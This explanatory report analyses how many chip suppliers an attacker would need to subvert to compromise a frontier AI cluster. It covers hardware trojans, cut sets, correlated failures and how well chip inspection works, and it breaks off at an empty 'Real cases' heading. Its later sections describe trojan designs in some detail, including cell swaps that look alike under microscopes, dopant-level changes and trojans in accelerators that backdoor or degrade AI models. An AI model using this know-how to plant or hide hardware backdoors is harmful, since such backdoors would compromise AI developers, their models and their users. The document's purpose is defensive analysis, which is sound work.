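# Who makes the chips in frontier AI clusters, and how many suppliers a fleet-wide compromise would need

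## Chips in an AI cluster and how they are made

An AI cluster is a large group of computers that work together to train or run AI models. Most of the computation is done by accelerators, which are chips specialised for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. A frontier cluster holds many thousands of them. Other chips store data, carry it between accelerators, start the machines and regulate their power. Only a few firms design and manufacture these parts, and the most important is the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC.

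An AI developer often uses several clusters, which together form its fleet. The developer cannot fully check the chips it buys, so it relies on the firms that designed, fabricated, packaged and assembled them. A supplier, or an intruder inside one, could alter a chip on purpose, and the change could reach many machines at once. A fleet-wide compromise is a malicious change to nearly all of the fleet's chips of whichever kind the attacker needs. The number of suppliers an attacker would have to subvert depends on which chips a cluster contains, what each chip handles, and how many finished chips a single change in production affects.

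### One rack, part by part

Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 is a rack of 18 compute trays and 9 switch trays, and Nvidia lists it as in full production. *NVIDIA Vera Rubin POD*, Nvidia's overview of the product family, gives a total of nearly 1,300 chips per rack. The table lists the main chips in Nvidia's reference design, with per-tray and per-package counts converted to rack totals.

| Part | Number per rack | Position |
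|---|---|---|
| Rubin compute die | 144 | two in each of 72 GPU packages |
| HBM4 memory stack | 576 | eight in each GPU package |
| Vera host processor | 36 | one for every two GPUs |
| NVLink 6 scale-up switch | 36 | four in each switch tray |
| ConnectX-9 network chip | 144 | eight in each compute tray |
| BlueField-4 DPU | 18 | one in each compute tray |
| Baseboard management controller | at least 18 | on the DPU and management modules |

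Nvidia calls its accelerators GPUs (graphics processing units) after their original use. A Rubin GPU is a package containing several dies, which are pieces of patterned silicon cut from a wafer. Two compute dies do the arithmetic. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes each as "reticle-sized", meaning about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure. Smaller dies beside them connect the GPU to the host processor and to other GPUs.

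High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits next to the compute dies in the same package. It consists of stacks of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, and holds the numbers the GPU is working on, including the model's weights (its learned values). Nvidia's *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform* lists up to 288 gigabytes of HBM per Rubin GPU and a top transfer rate of 22 terabytes per second.

The host processor, Vera, launches programs, fetches data and keeps the GPUs supplied with work. It has wide access to memory and network traffic. Nvidia says Vera and its GPUs share one address space, so software can treat the memory of both as a single pool. According to Chu and colleagues, traffic from a GPU to the network also passes through Vera in this generation, because the Rubin GPU lacks the bandwidth to connect directly to both of its network chips.

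Inside the rack, the 72 GPUs exchange data through the scale-up switches, which let any GPU reach any other. During training, many GPUs compute partial results that must be added together, and the NVLink 6 switch does part of that addition. A fault in the switch could therefore change a sum as well as lose a message.

Data leaving the rack goes through a network interface card (NIC). The ConnectX-9 chip on that card paces the traffic and can encrypt it. A data processing unit (DPU) is a NIC with its own processors for security, storage and management tasks. The BlueField-4 DPU combines a 64-core processor with a ConnectX-9, and it can also control the tray's eight other network chips. It is expensive, though, and Chu and colleagues expect most of the largest cloud companies to use their own DPU or a plain ConnectX-9 instead.

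The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small chip that can monitor, restart and reprogram a server remotely. In August 2025, Nvidia engineer Donald Shannon posted a Linux patch, *Add NVIDIA VR144NVL board*, for a management board built around ASPEED's AST2600 BMC. The name appears to refer to this rack, which Nvidia then called NVL144 because it was counting compute dies instead of packages. The names of some of the board's output signals indicate control over the processor's boot device, forced recovery, shutdown requests and main power. BMCs normally communicate over a network separate from the one that carries model data, and server maker Gigabyte's parts list, *AI DLC Rack NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, includes two switches for that separate network.

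The last two kinds of chip in the rack are retimers and power controllers. A retimer receives a high-speed signal that has weakened along a wire and sends out a clean copy. Many servers have retimers on their boards, but in these racks they are mainly in the pluggable optical modules that connect copper to fibre. Nvidia's newest network switches no longer use those modules. Power controllers manage the circuits that reduce the supply from 50 volts to 12 and then to about 1 volt for the processors. A Rubin GPU can draw 2,300 watts, which at 1 volt is a current of about 2,300 amperes, so a wrong controller setting could cause errors or physical damage.

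Racks connect to each other through separate network switches, each built around one or more switch ASICs (application-specific integrated circuits, chips designed for one job). One such chip, Nvidia's Spectrum-6, moves 102.4 terabits per second. Some buyers use switch chips from Broadcom or Cisco instead. In clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs, data traveling between distant racks passes through several layers of these switches.

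Chu and colleagues report that Nvidia lets customers substitute their own designs in the compute tray only for the DPU, power delivery and management modules. Two developers with this rack will therefore have the same compute dies, host processors and scale-up switches, but may well have different chips for starting and powering the machines.

### From circuit description to finished rack

Chip design begins with a circuit description, code that specifies what the circuit does with its data at each tick of the clock. The chip designer's engineers rarely write all of it themselves. Specialist firms license IP blocks, which are ready-made circuits such as memory interfaces or processor cores, and deliver them as code or as finished drawings. Nvidia's BlueField-4 chip, for instance, uses processor cores designed by Arm, while Nvidia designed the cores in its Vera chip itself.

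Electronic design automation (EDA) software, which the designer licenses from another kind of firm, turns the description into a network of logic gates. It then places the gates, routes the wires between them and checks the result. Some chip companies hire a design partner for this stage. The output is the layout file, a geometric drawing of every layer of the chip. The designer or its partner sends that file to a foundry, a firm that fabricates chips for others. TSMC is the foundry for most frontier accelerators.

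The foundry, or a specialist mask maker, converts the layout into masks. A mask is the patterned plate from which one layer of the chip is printed, and a modern processor needs dozens. Mask engineers first adjust the shapes to compensate for distortions in printing, so the finished masks do not exactly match the designer's file. At the fabrication plant, a lithography machine projects each pattern repeatedly onto a silicon wafer, and other machines etch, coat and chemically treat the wafer between one pattern and the next.

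The next step is wafer test, in which the foundry or a testing firm touches fine probes to the contacts of each die, runs test patterns and records which dies fail. It then saws the wafer apart, or passes it on for sawing, and the good dies go to the packaging plant.

Meanwhile, a memory maker produces the HBM. It fabricates DRAM wafers, stacks the dies on a base die, and joins the layers with vertical connections. The base die is a logic die through which all the stack's data passes. The memory maker tests each finished stack and ships it to the same packaging plant as the compute dies.

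The packaging firm attaches compute dies and HBM stacks to an interposer, a layer of very fine wiring that joins them. TSMC's process for this is CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* tracks it alongside logic wafers and HBM as one of the three main manufacturing inputs to an accelerator. The packager then mounts the assembly on a substrate, a small multilayer circuit board from a separate supplier, which spreads the tiny contacts far enough apart for an ordinary board. At final test, a packaging or testing firm runs the complete package and sorts it by performance.

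Finished packages go to contract manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, which solder them to boards and fit the boards into trays. The same company or another server maker then installs the trays in racks for delivery to the data centre. In Epoch AI's model of 2025 production, logic dies are fabricated roughly 16 weeks before an accelerator ships and go through CoWoS packaging roughly 8 weeks before. If a buyer found a malicious circuit in the first chips of a new design, about four months of further production could already contain it.

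### Hardware trojans

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuit. It usually has two parts, a trigger that activates it and a payload that does the harm. For example, the trigger could be a small comparator added to a network chip that checks every 64-bit value on an internal connection against one stored number. When a value matches, the payload holds the chip in reset, so the chip stops working.

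Ordinary testing would almost certainly miss it. There are $2^{64}$ possible values, about 18 billion billion, so a tester who tried a billion random ones per second would wait about 585 years on average for a match. An attacker who knows the number only has to get it sent to the chip. But in a fleet of 100,000 such chips, each handling a billion random values per second, one would fail by accident about every two days.

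Real triggers could take other forms, such as a counter that runs out after a year or an unusual sequence of instructions. Some trojans need no trigger. For example, a wire made slightly too thin will wear out early. A software update cannot remove an altered circuit. At best, it can keep the trigger from occurring or stop using the affected part of the chip.

How far the change spreads depends on the stage at which someone makes it. The foundry reuses its masks on many wafers, so a circuit added to the layout file ends up in every mask set made from that file and in every die printed from those masks. One altered layout for Rubin's compute die would put 144 altered dies in each rack. Changing a single mask can affect fewer dies, because a high-volume plant may own several copies of that mask, and only the wafers exposed through the altered copy would carry the change.

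By contrast, someone who solders an extra component onto a finished board changes one tray, and would have to repeat the work for every other tray in the fleet. But if an attacker alters the drawing from which a factory makes its boards, or the software image it loads onto every BMC, the change is copied to every board that uses it, just as a change to a mask is copied to every chip made with that mask.

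This copying also creates a risk for the attacker. Nvidia sells the same GPU to many customers, so a trojan aimed at one developer would also be in the other customers' GPUs, and any of those customers might find it.

### Three harms

An attacker could use a trojan to disable chips, corrupt their computation or steal data. These goals have quite different requirements for the chip that carries the trojan.

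Disabling chips requires the least of the payload, which doesn't need to interpret any data. A compute die could stop responding, a power controller could cut the voltage, or a BMC could hold a server in shutdown. The effect depends on how much redundancy the part has. Nvidia says the rack can keep running with several switch trays out of service, so disabling only a few scale-up switches might slow the rack without stopping it.

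Corrupting computation means making chips return wrong results while they keep running. The trojan has to be in a part that stores or processes the numbers, which could be a compute die, the HBM, the host processor or a scale-up switch that adds partial sums. Random errors could waste a training run or make a model worse. Giving a model a specific behaviour the attacker wants looks much harder, because a circuit inside a chip handles streams of numbers without any information about what they represent in the model. The chip's designers also fixed that circuit long before anyone chose the model.

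Stealing model weights, training data or users' messages requires access to the data and a way to send it out of the building. An HBM stack holds weights but has no connection beyond its own package. A network chip has an outside connection, and if it encrypts the data, it also handles that data in readable form. Switches further along receive only encrypted data. A BMC has a separate network but normally no direct access to the weights. Theft may therefore require cooperating changes in two chips from different suppliers, while changing one chip could be enough to disable a fleet.

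## Points of trust and independence

To work out how many suppliers an attacker would have to subvert, we count points of trust. A point of trust is a party whose work on a chip the buyer relies on because the buyer cannot fully check it. The foundry that fabricates a GPU die is a clear example, since ordinary tests can miss a trojan.

According to *ZTEE*, an essay on chip supply chains by the blockchain research group Flashbots, most chip designs are secret, so a buyer has to assume that the designer added no circuit for leaking keys and that the foundry built what the designer drew. After fabrication, as many as ten more parties may get access to the chip during steps such as packaging and testing. Access alone doesn't allow every kind of attack, since a courier, for example, could swap a chip for a counterfeit but could not rewire the die.

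### Stages, bottlenecks and market shares

An insertion point is a stage of design or production at which someone could physically make a malicious change, such as mask making or packaging. A point of trust is a party, and one party often handles several stages. Flashbots' example is Intel, which designs and fabricates its own secure processors and also runs the service that remote users rely on to verify them. TSMC fabricates many accelerator dies and then packages them. An attacker who controlled TSMC could tamper with chips at both stages, so counting stages would overstate the number of parties the attacker must compromise. Counting stages can also understate that number, because several firms may package chips for one fleet.

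A supply bottleneck is a firm whose absence would stop production. Whether it is also a point of trust depends on the attack. Suppose only one company makes an insulating film that every advanced chip package needs. If its plant burned down, accelerator production would stop once stocks ran out. But the film contains no transistors, so the company has no way to add a circuit that recognises a trigger, changes a sum or copies data. At worst, it could ship film that cracks or leaks current after some months of use, with little control over when or where the chips failed. The company is therefore not a point of trust for theft or corrupted computation, and at most a crude one for disabling chips.

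Market share is misleading in a different way. A small firm that makes baseboard management controllers might have tiny revenue next to a GPU or memory maker. But if its controller is in every server of a fleet, the firm is a point of trust for the whole fleet, because a malicious controller could cut the power or change each server's startup software. Even the firm's share of the world controller market is a poor guide to what one buyer uses. A firm with 5% of world sales might supply the controllers for all of one AI developer's servers, and the market leader might supply none.

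### Reach

The reach of a point of trust is the share of a fleet's chips that passes through it, counting only chips of the kind the attacker needs. A foundry that fabricates every compute die in a fleet has a reach of 100% for an attack on compute dies, even if it makes none of the memory. A fleet-wide compromise requires either one point of trust with a reach close to 100% or several whose combined reach is that high.

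A memory maker's parts can be in a larger share of a fleet's GPUs than its share of the HBM supply. Suppose one maker supplies 30% of the HBM stacks for a fleet of Rubin GPUs, which use eight stacks each. If the packager never mixes brands within a package, that maker's parts are in 30% of the GPUs. If the packager instead picks each GPU's stacks at random, about 94% of the GPUs contain at least one of that maker's stacks, and an attack that needs only one compromised stack per GPU could reach all of them.

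Reach is also an upper limit, since an intruder who alters one copy of a mask affects only part of a foundry's output.

### When two suppliers count as one

Two points of trust are independent if compromising one does not make it easier to compromise the other. Companies that look separate are often not independent in this sense, for reasons that vary from case to case.

If one firm owns two factories, an intruder who bribes a technician at one gets no access to the other. But the factories probably share a corporate network, a store of layout files and some of their engineers. If an attacker alters a layout in the shared store, both factories will make the altered chip, so they are a single point of trust for that attack.

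Two firms with different owners, sites and staff may still design their chips with the same software. An intruder at the software vendor could alter a tool that both firms install, and so reach both designs without breaking into either firm. The altered tool would still have to recognise each design and make a change to it that is useful to the intruder.

Two firms may share no files, staff or tools, but if they are under the same government, it may be able to order both to cooperate and forbid both from telling their customers. Subverting both may then be little harder for that government than subverting one, although a criminal group would still face two separate targets. Whether two suppliers are independent therefore depends on the attacker.

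The shared owner, shared software and shared government are all common causes. A common cause is one owner, site, tool, person or government through which an attacker could compromise several points of trust at once. To find common causes, a buyer has to know its suppliers' suppliers, and many buyers don't. Plexal and GCSCC's *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a British study by an innovation company and an Oxford University research centre, found that 78% of workshop participants said their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain. The survey behind the study had only 18 respondents, from 13 organisations in fields such as finance and logistics, so the result may not hold for the largest AI developers.

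### Cut sets and the two-foundry fleet

Safety engineers use fault trees as a standard way to work out which combinations of failures are dangerous. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes how the analyst starts from an accident and works back to the component failures that could produce it. IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* explains the two main connections. An AND gate means that all the failures below it must happen, as when every one of several backup pumps has to break, while an OR gate means that any one is enough. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' glossary entry *Minimal Cut Set Approach* defines a minimal cut set as the smallest combination of component and human failures that together cause the accident.

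For chips, the accident is a successful attack and the failures are compromised suppliers. A cut set is a set of points of trust whose joint compromise is enough for a stated attack. It is minimal if leaving out any member would make it insufficient. A minimal cut set with one member is a single point of failure.

Suppose that foundry A makes half of a fleet's accelerators and foundry B makes the other half. An attacker who wants to shut down the whole fleet needs a trojan in every chip, so they must compromise both foundries, and the only minimal cut set is {A, B}. An attacker who wants to steal a model that runs on both halves, and who already has a way to get data out of the building, needs only one compromised chip that holds the weights. Compromising either foundry is enough, so {A} and {B} are each minimal cut sets.

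Suppose an attacker tries to compromise every foundry that supplies a fleet, and each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success. With one foundry, the attacker has a 10% chance of achieving either a complete shutdown, which requires compromising every chip, or theft, which requires compromising at least one. Adding a second foundry lowers the chance of a complete shutdown to 1% but raises the chance of theft to 19%.

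Both foundries might send their dies to one packaging firm, P. If P could add a component that disables the finished accelerator, then {P} is a minimal cut set for the shutdown, alongside {A, B}, and the second foundry gives no protection against an attack through P. A government that controls both A and B is a common cause but not a supplier, so {A, B} is still the cut set, but compromising both foundries may take no more effort than compromising one.

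Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, discuss a real system with the same structure, the 13 root servers that help computers find Internet addresses. The service is meant to continue as long as any one of them works. Physically destroying all the servers takes close to 13 times the effort of destroying one, and the same holds for guessing their passwords if each server has a different one. But if all the servers contain the same software flaw, the extra servers add almost nothing to the attacker's effort. An attacker might even be able to corrupt the whole group by damaging one server, in which case having 13 only provides more places to start.

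Some designers have built systems in which an attacker must compromise every supplier. *A Touch of Evil* (Mavroudis, Cvrcek et al., 2017) describes Myst, a device that stores cryptographic keys. It divides each key among several chips, which sign or decrypt messages together, and no chip ever holds the whole key. If the chips come from separate supply chains and at least one is uncompromised, the attacker cannot reconstruct the key. The prototype used 120 security chips and added less than 1% to the computation for signing and decryption.

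Myst supports the claim that a second supplier can make theft harder, but only for a system that splits the secret. An AI cluster that runs complete copies of a model on both A's and B's chips doesn't split it. Mavroudis and colleagues also state that their guarantee assumes the attacker cannot breach all the supply chains.

### Separately made things that fail together

The 1% in the two-foundry example assumes statistical independence, which means that knowing an attacker succeeded at A doesn't change the estimated chance of success at B. This is a stronger condition than the one defined above. If one attacker in five is a skilled intelligence service that succeeds at any given foundry half the time, and all other attackers always fail, each foundry still has a 10% chance of being compromised. But both are compromised in 5% of cases instead of 1%. Breaking into A doesn't help the service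 at B, but the same skill makes it more likely than other attackers to succeed at both.

For this reason, Littlewood and Strigini criticise a definition from encryption research under which two methods are independent if compromising one reveals nothing that helps compromise the other. They accept that such separation matters, but point out that the definition leaves out other reasons why both might fail.

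Software engineers met the same problem in N-version programming, a technique in which several teams write programs for the same task and a computer takes the majority answer. The technique works best if the programs rarely fail on the same input, and its early supporters expected separate teams to make unrelated mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

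Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide, from simulated radar echoes, whether to launch an interceptor missile. The experimenters told the students not to discuss the work among themselves, and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 random test cases. They then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared each program's 241 outputs per input with those of a reference program.

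Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, roughly ten times the 126 or so expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Several students had made similar mistakes in the harder geometry without copying one another, and programs from both universities failed together. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a line by measuring the angle they form, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case.

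Supporters of N-version programming objected that the students had worked too casually and that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed to a NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities. Its programmers had followed a method close to the one the critics recommended, and its analysts also rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently.

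More recent experiments replace the students with AI systems. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to coding agents built on models from several companies. They tested 48 programs in three programming languages and counted 429 joint failures, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the programs computed the same wrong circle around three points. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used 12 models and 224 programming problems. Voting among three programs gave 43% of the reliability improvement expected from independent failures, and less than 30% when the same model wrote all three.

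Voting helped in all these experiments. In Knight and Leveson's data, the average program failed on about 7 inputs in 10,000, and the average voting group of three failed on about 4 in 100,000. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one problem they tested and did not claim that separate versions are useless.

The tenfold excess does not carry over to deliberate attacks on chips, because it measures how often people make the same mistake on a hard problem, and two foundries will not add the same trojan by accident. The bugs in the programs are more comparable to gaps in the firms' security. Two foundries that buy the same machines, hire people with the same training and follow the same security standard may well leave the same gaps, and an attacker who has exploited a gap at one foundry can try it at the other.

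A deliberate attacker can also make joint failure more or less likely than chance. An attacker who finds a common cause of failure will use it. But one with a small team may be unable to attack two distant sites at once, and Littlewood and Strigini note that distance can then make joint failure rarer than independence would predict. They also distinguish between keeping two systems apart and choosing them so that each is strong where the other is weak. For a chip buyer, the second would mean looking for a foundry in another country with different design software and equipment suppliers, where one exists. The experiments don't show how much protection this would give, but they are good evidence against assuming that two suppliers will fail independently because they work separately.

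### The argument in five premises

The case for worrying about fleet-wide compromise has five premises. Together, they imply that an attacker who subverts a few suppliers, or possibly one, can harm a whole fleet. The argument fails for any kind of chip for which a premise is false. Each premise below comes with the strongest objection to it.

1. Few firms make the chips in a frontier fleet. A developer can, however, divide its fleet among different accelerators, memory makers and network vendors, so that no small group of firms reaches all of it.

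2. Each of these firms can alter what it makes. But a foundry receives a drawing with billions of transistors and no explanation of what they do, and an intruder there would have to find the right wires and get the change past the firm's own engineers.

3. The buyer would not notice. Yet every copy of a trojan is another chance for someone to find it. As Flashbots observes, merely comparing chips with one another won't work if all of them carry it.

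4. One change reaches the fleet. Against this, developers run several generations of chips at once and manufacturers revise their designs, so a single change may cover only part of a fleet and will disappear as the developer replaces old machines.

5. The attacker can put the change to use. This may be the hardest step, because the attacker has to fix the circuit before the model exists and later get a trigger into a guarded data centre, or stolen data out of it.

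## What a buyer can check in a finished chip

A buyer does not need to trust a supplier whose work it can fully check. If a laboratory could compare every circuit in a finished GPU with the designer's drawing, it would find any trojan added at the foundry, and the foundry would no longer count among the suppliers the buyer must trust. The second and third premises, that a supplier can alter what it makes and that the buyer would not notice, therefore depend on how good the available checks are.

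How much a buyer can check depends partly on whether it has the chip's layout file. The chip designer, which buys fabrication from the foundry, has this file. An AI developer that buys finished accelerators normally doesn't, so it has much less to compare the chip with. Google is both a chip designer and an AI developer, since it designs its own accelerators.

### Electrical tests

Every chip already goes through functional testing, in which a machine feeds inputs to the chip and compares the outputs with those the design should produce. This works well for manufacturing defects, because a broken wire usually spoils many outputs. It would also catch a trojan that is always active and changes results. It would almost never catch a trojan that activates only on a rare 64-bit value, and it could not catch a change that only has an effect after the test.

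Side-channel comparison measures by-products of computation, such as power use, signal delay or electromagnetic emissions. An added circuit draws a little current even before it is triggered, so the tester doesn't need to know the trigger. But the effect can be much smaller than the normal variation between chips. A trojan that added 0.01% to the 2,300 watts of a Rubin GPU would add 0.23 watts. If manufacturing variation made two clean GPUs differ by 1%, the gap would be 23 watts, a hundred times as large. Measuring one region of the chip at a time makes a trojan easier to detect. *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband, 2025) still lists noise, poor localisation and the frequent need for clean reference chips as limits of the method.

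Engineers call such a reference a golden chip. Comparing other chips with it is useful when only some carry a trojan, for example because an intruder altered one copy of a mask. In a fleet-wide compromise, there may be no clean chip to compare with. A buyer could take several dies from one wafer, destroy one to examine its circuits, and treat the others as clean if it passes, but the comparison is then only as reliable as that examination.

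### Comparing a die with its drawing

To examine the circuits, a laboratory grinds and etches away material until it reaches the transistors, photographs them with a scanning electron microscope (SEM), and compares the pictures with the layout file. This destroys the die. X-ray and infrared imaging leave the die intact, but high-resolution X-ray imaging has so far required a synchrotron, a kind of particle accelerator, and infrared imaging shows less detail.

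Because imaging destroys the dies it examines, it is much better suited to finding a trojan in a whole fleet than one aimed at a few machines, as long as the trojan shows up in the images. If 90% of dies carry the trojan, two picked at random have a 99% chance of including at least one that does. If only 1% carry it, the laboratory would have to destroy about 300 dies for a 95% chance of including one.

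Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested this in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* on four real chips made at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres (nm). The figures refer to manufacturing generations, and a smaller one means denser circuits. Like most digital chips, the four consisted mainly of standard cells, small ready-made logic circuits that design software takes from a library and places in rows, with filler cells in the gaps.

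Thorben Moos had designed the chips during his doctoral research. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that nobody could add a trojan to them after manufacture, so he edited the layout files instead. Each chip then differed from its file in ten places. In four, the chip had a logic cell where the file showed filler, as if someone had added the cell. In the other six, the chip and the file had different logic cells. A second team photographed the chips and looked for the differences without knowing where they were.

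That team found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.41 million cells. It found all 16 added cells and 21 of the 24 replaced ones, and all three misses were on the 28 nm chip. It also flagged 517 cells that nobody had changed, 360 of them on the 28 nm chip. Dust and debris caused 161 of these false alarms. Photographing each chip took 23 to 53 hours, and the software took another 2 to 5.

Puschner and colleagues concluded that changes to a chip can be detected with high accuracy if the images are good enough. But their red team placed its changes at random and was not trying to build a working trojan. A real attacker could choose replacements that look like the original cells.

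### Cells that look the same

*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, March 2026) re-examines the same images to find out why the 28 nm chip was harder to check. A better microscope would solve the problem if the cause was blurred or noisy images, but not if the cells themselves looked more alike.

In these pictures, the clearest features of a cell are its vias, vertical connections that appear as bright dots. The researchers combined up to 50 pictures of each type of cell to get a clean pattern of dots. They then compared every pair of types that had the same width but different functions, since only a swap between such types would fit and change the chip's behaviour. A similarity score of 1 meant that all the dots coincided.

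The average score was 0.5 at 28 nm and between 0.35 and 0.37 in the three older libraries. The 28 nm library had five pairs with a score of 1, the 90 nm and 40 nm libraries had one each, and the 65 nm library had none, though its closest pair scored 0.97. Most of the look-alikes were logical opposites, such as a cell that passes a signal on unchanged and one that inverts it.

Dorschel and colleagues also used the dot patterns as a detection method and repeated the original test on the replaced cells:

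| Generation | Cells on chip | Found by Puschner and colleagues | Their false alarms | Found by Dorschel and colleagues | Their false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | over 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The three changes missed in 2023 were visible, and better software was enough to find them. The new method raises thousands of false alarms on the 65 nm chip because it mistakes bright artefacts in the images for vias. The older method works better on that chip.

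If an attacker replaces a cell with its exact look-alike, the dots don't show which of the two is there, however sharp the picture. The 2023 result therefore holds for most replacements but not for the ones a careful attacker would choose. Exposing the lowest wiring layer from the front would help distinguish some pairs, but probably not these opposites.

To show that such swaps could do harm, the researchers designed a backdoor for Ibex, a small open-source processor, but did not manufacture it. Replacing three cells in a 65 nm version, or two in a 28 nm version, makes the processor treat every program as having the highest privileges. The backdoor has no trigger, so it would become obvious as soon as a program attempted something forbidden and succeeded. This significantly limits the result, because a swap that is invisible in the pictures may still fail an ordinary functional test. Hiding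 the backdoor behind a trigger would take many more replaced cells, each of which would also have to go unnoticed under the microscope.

Designers can also avoid the problem by leaving out some types of cell. Omitting nine types from the 28 nm design removed all five exact pairs and increased the chip's area by 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. An attacker could still insert one of the nine, but it would no longer match any cell in the drawing. Dorschel and colleagues expect look-alikes to become more common in newer generations, but their only evidence is one 28 nm library.

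### From one square millimetre to a GPU

The imaged part of the 28 nm chip measured 0.96 square millimetres and took about 36 hours to photograph. A reticle-sized die measures about 858 square millimetres, so one microscope working at the same speed would need roughly 32,000 hours, or 3.7 years, to photograph it. Twenty microscopes could do it in a little over two months, and some microscopes are built specifically for chips. But a 3 nm die has much finer features, so it would need more and sharper pictures.

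The false alarms look more manageable. According to Popryho and colleagues, large modern chips contain tens to hundreds of millions of standard cells. At the rate the first study found for its 28 nm chip, 100 million cells would produce about 25,000 false alarms. An analyst who spent a minute on each would need around 400 hours, which is feasible for a product that sells in the millions. It is unknown whether the rate would stay the same at 3 nm.

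Photographs of the transistor layer also leave out most of the wiring above it. Checking the connections requires removing and photographing the metal layers one by one, which is slower and more error-prone.

All of this assumes that the laboratory has a correct layout file. Imaging can show that the foundry built what the designer drew, but it can't reveal a trojan that was already in the layout, such as one added by malicious design software. Without the file, an AI developer would have to reconstruct the circuit from images and then work out what billions of transistors do. Parts added later in the package need their own inspection, even if the die is clean.

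Research on detecting trojans in design files, before fabrication, has a similar problem of scale. Popryho and colleagues note that most public test circuits have 1,000 to 10,000 gates, while production designs have 1 million to 100 million. They built an automatic system that adds harmless trojan-like patterns to large designs so that others can test detectors on them. Several current machine-learning detectors failed to find the patterns. The system took about an hour on a design with nearly 10 million connections, which suggests that finding an inconspicuous place for a trojan in a large chip can be fast and automated. But the system started from a list of gates and connections, which an intruder at a foundry would first have to recover from the layout.

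### Demonstrated trojans

Some published trojans are even harder to see under a microscope than a swapped cell. In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013), Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues changed only the doping of some transistors. Doping adds small amounts of other elements to silicon to control how it conducts, and changing it doesn't alter the chip's shapes or wires. They worked with circuit designs and simulations and did not make a chip. Dorschel and colleagues cite the attack as one that can evade both optical inspection and electrical testing. Later researchers made doping differences visible in an electron microscope, but getting images of uniform quality across a whole die would be expensive and difficult.

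In *A2: Analog Malicious Hardware* (2016), Yang, Hicks and colleagues went further towards a real attack by having a chip fabricated with the trojan inside. The trojan, A2, is a very small addition to a simple processor. It gives a program full control of the processor after an unusual sequence of activity, and a range of ordinary test programs did not trigger it. This is good evidence that such a trojan works in silicon, though the processor was tiny compared with a GPU and used a much older manufacturing process. As a defence, *T-TER* (2019) proposes routing a chip's sensitive wires so that tampering with them becomes evident.

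Unlike those two attacks, the one in *Evil from Within*, by Warnecke, Speith and colleagues, was aimed at AI. A chip is finished before the model it will run exists, so they built a trojan that the attacker can program later. They added it to a commercial AI accelerator design running on an FPGA (field-programmable gate array), a chip whose logic the customer configures after manufacture. Once programmed, the trojan replaced 30 of a traffic-sign model's parameters as they entered the accelerator. The model then read about 78% of stop signs carrying a particular visual mark as right-of-way signs. Its accuracy on other images hardly changed. The trojan did not alter the copy of the model stored outside the accelerator, so checking that copy would not reveal the attack.

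The attacker needs access to the machine twice, once before the accelerator is made and again when it is in use, to obtain the model and load the replacement parameters. The second step could be harder than the first inside a guarded data centre. The researchers argue that the method would transfer to a custom chip such as Google's TPU, but they didn't test this. They also suggest that a user can check for the trojan by running the same inputs through the accelerator and through trusted software, and comparing the answers. This would expose it if the inputs happened to include the trigger.

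Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2025), in *HAMLOCK*, split a backdoor between the model and the chip. The altered model classifies every image normally on a clean chip, but a few of its internal values become unusually high when an image contains the trigger. A trojan in the chip detects those values and changes the answer. In simulation, this worked on 93% to 100% of triggered images. Using design software for a 45 nm process, the researchers estimated that the trojan added as little as 0.01% to the chip's area and power. They did not make a chip or test any hardware detection method. They argue that detection is practically impossible because the trojan is so small and because testers could not try enough inputs to set it off. They considered specialised chips for small devices, whose manufacturer receives the customer's model and can alter it, and excluded cloud GPUs. A frontier developer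 doesn't normally give its weights to its chip supplier, so an attacker would have to compromise both.

An attacker can reduce a model's accuracy without knowing anything about the model. Heidary and Joardar (2026), in *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition*, simulated a change to the wiring of a chip's multipliers that makes some transistors wear out early. The multipliers give correct results at first, so the chip passes its tests. After four simulated years, accuracy had fallen by an average of 51% for image classifiers, 26% for a model of chemical structures and 14% for a small language model.

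The change adds no circuitry, and photographs of the cells alone might not show it. But the evidence comes only from circuit simulations of a 22 nm process, using multipliers far simpler than a whole GPU. Accuracy in those simulations stayed roughly constant in the early years, so a developer that replaces its accelerators after three or four years might avoid much of the damage. The developer could also rerun a known calculation every month to see when the answers start to change.

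Of the trojans described here, only A2 was in fabricated silicon, and none was in anything close to a reticle-sized 3 nm die. A trojan is easier to hide in a larger chip, but an outsider would also find it harder to identify the right wires and predict how the change will behave. The experiments don't show which effect is larger.

### Real cases

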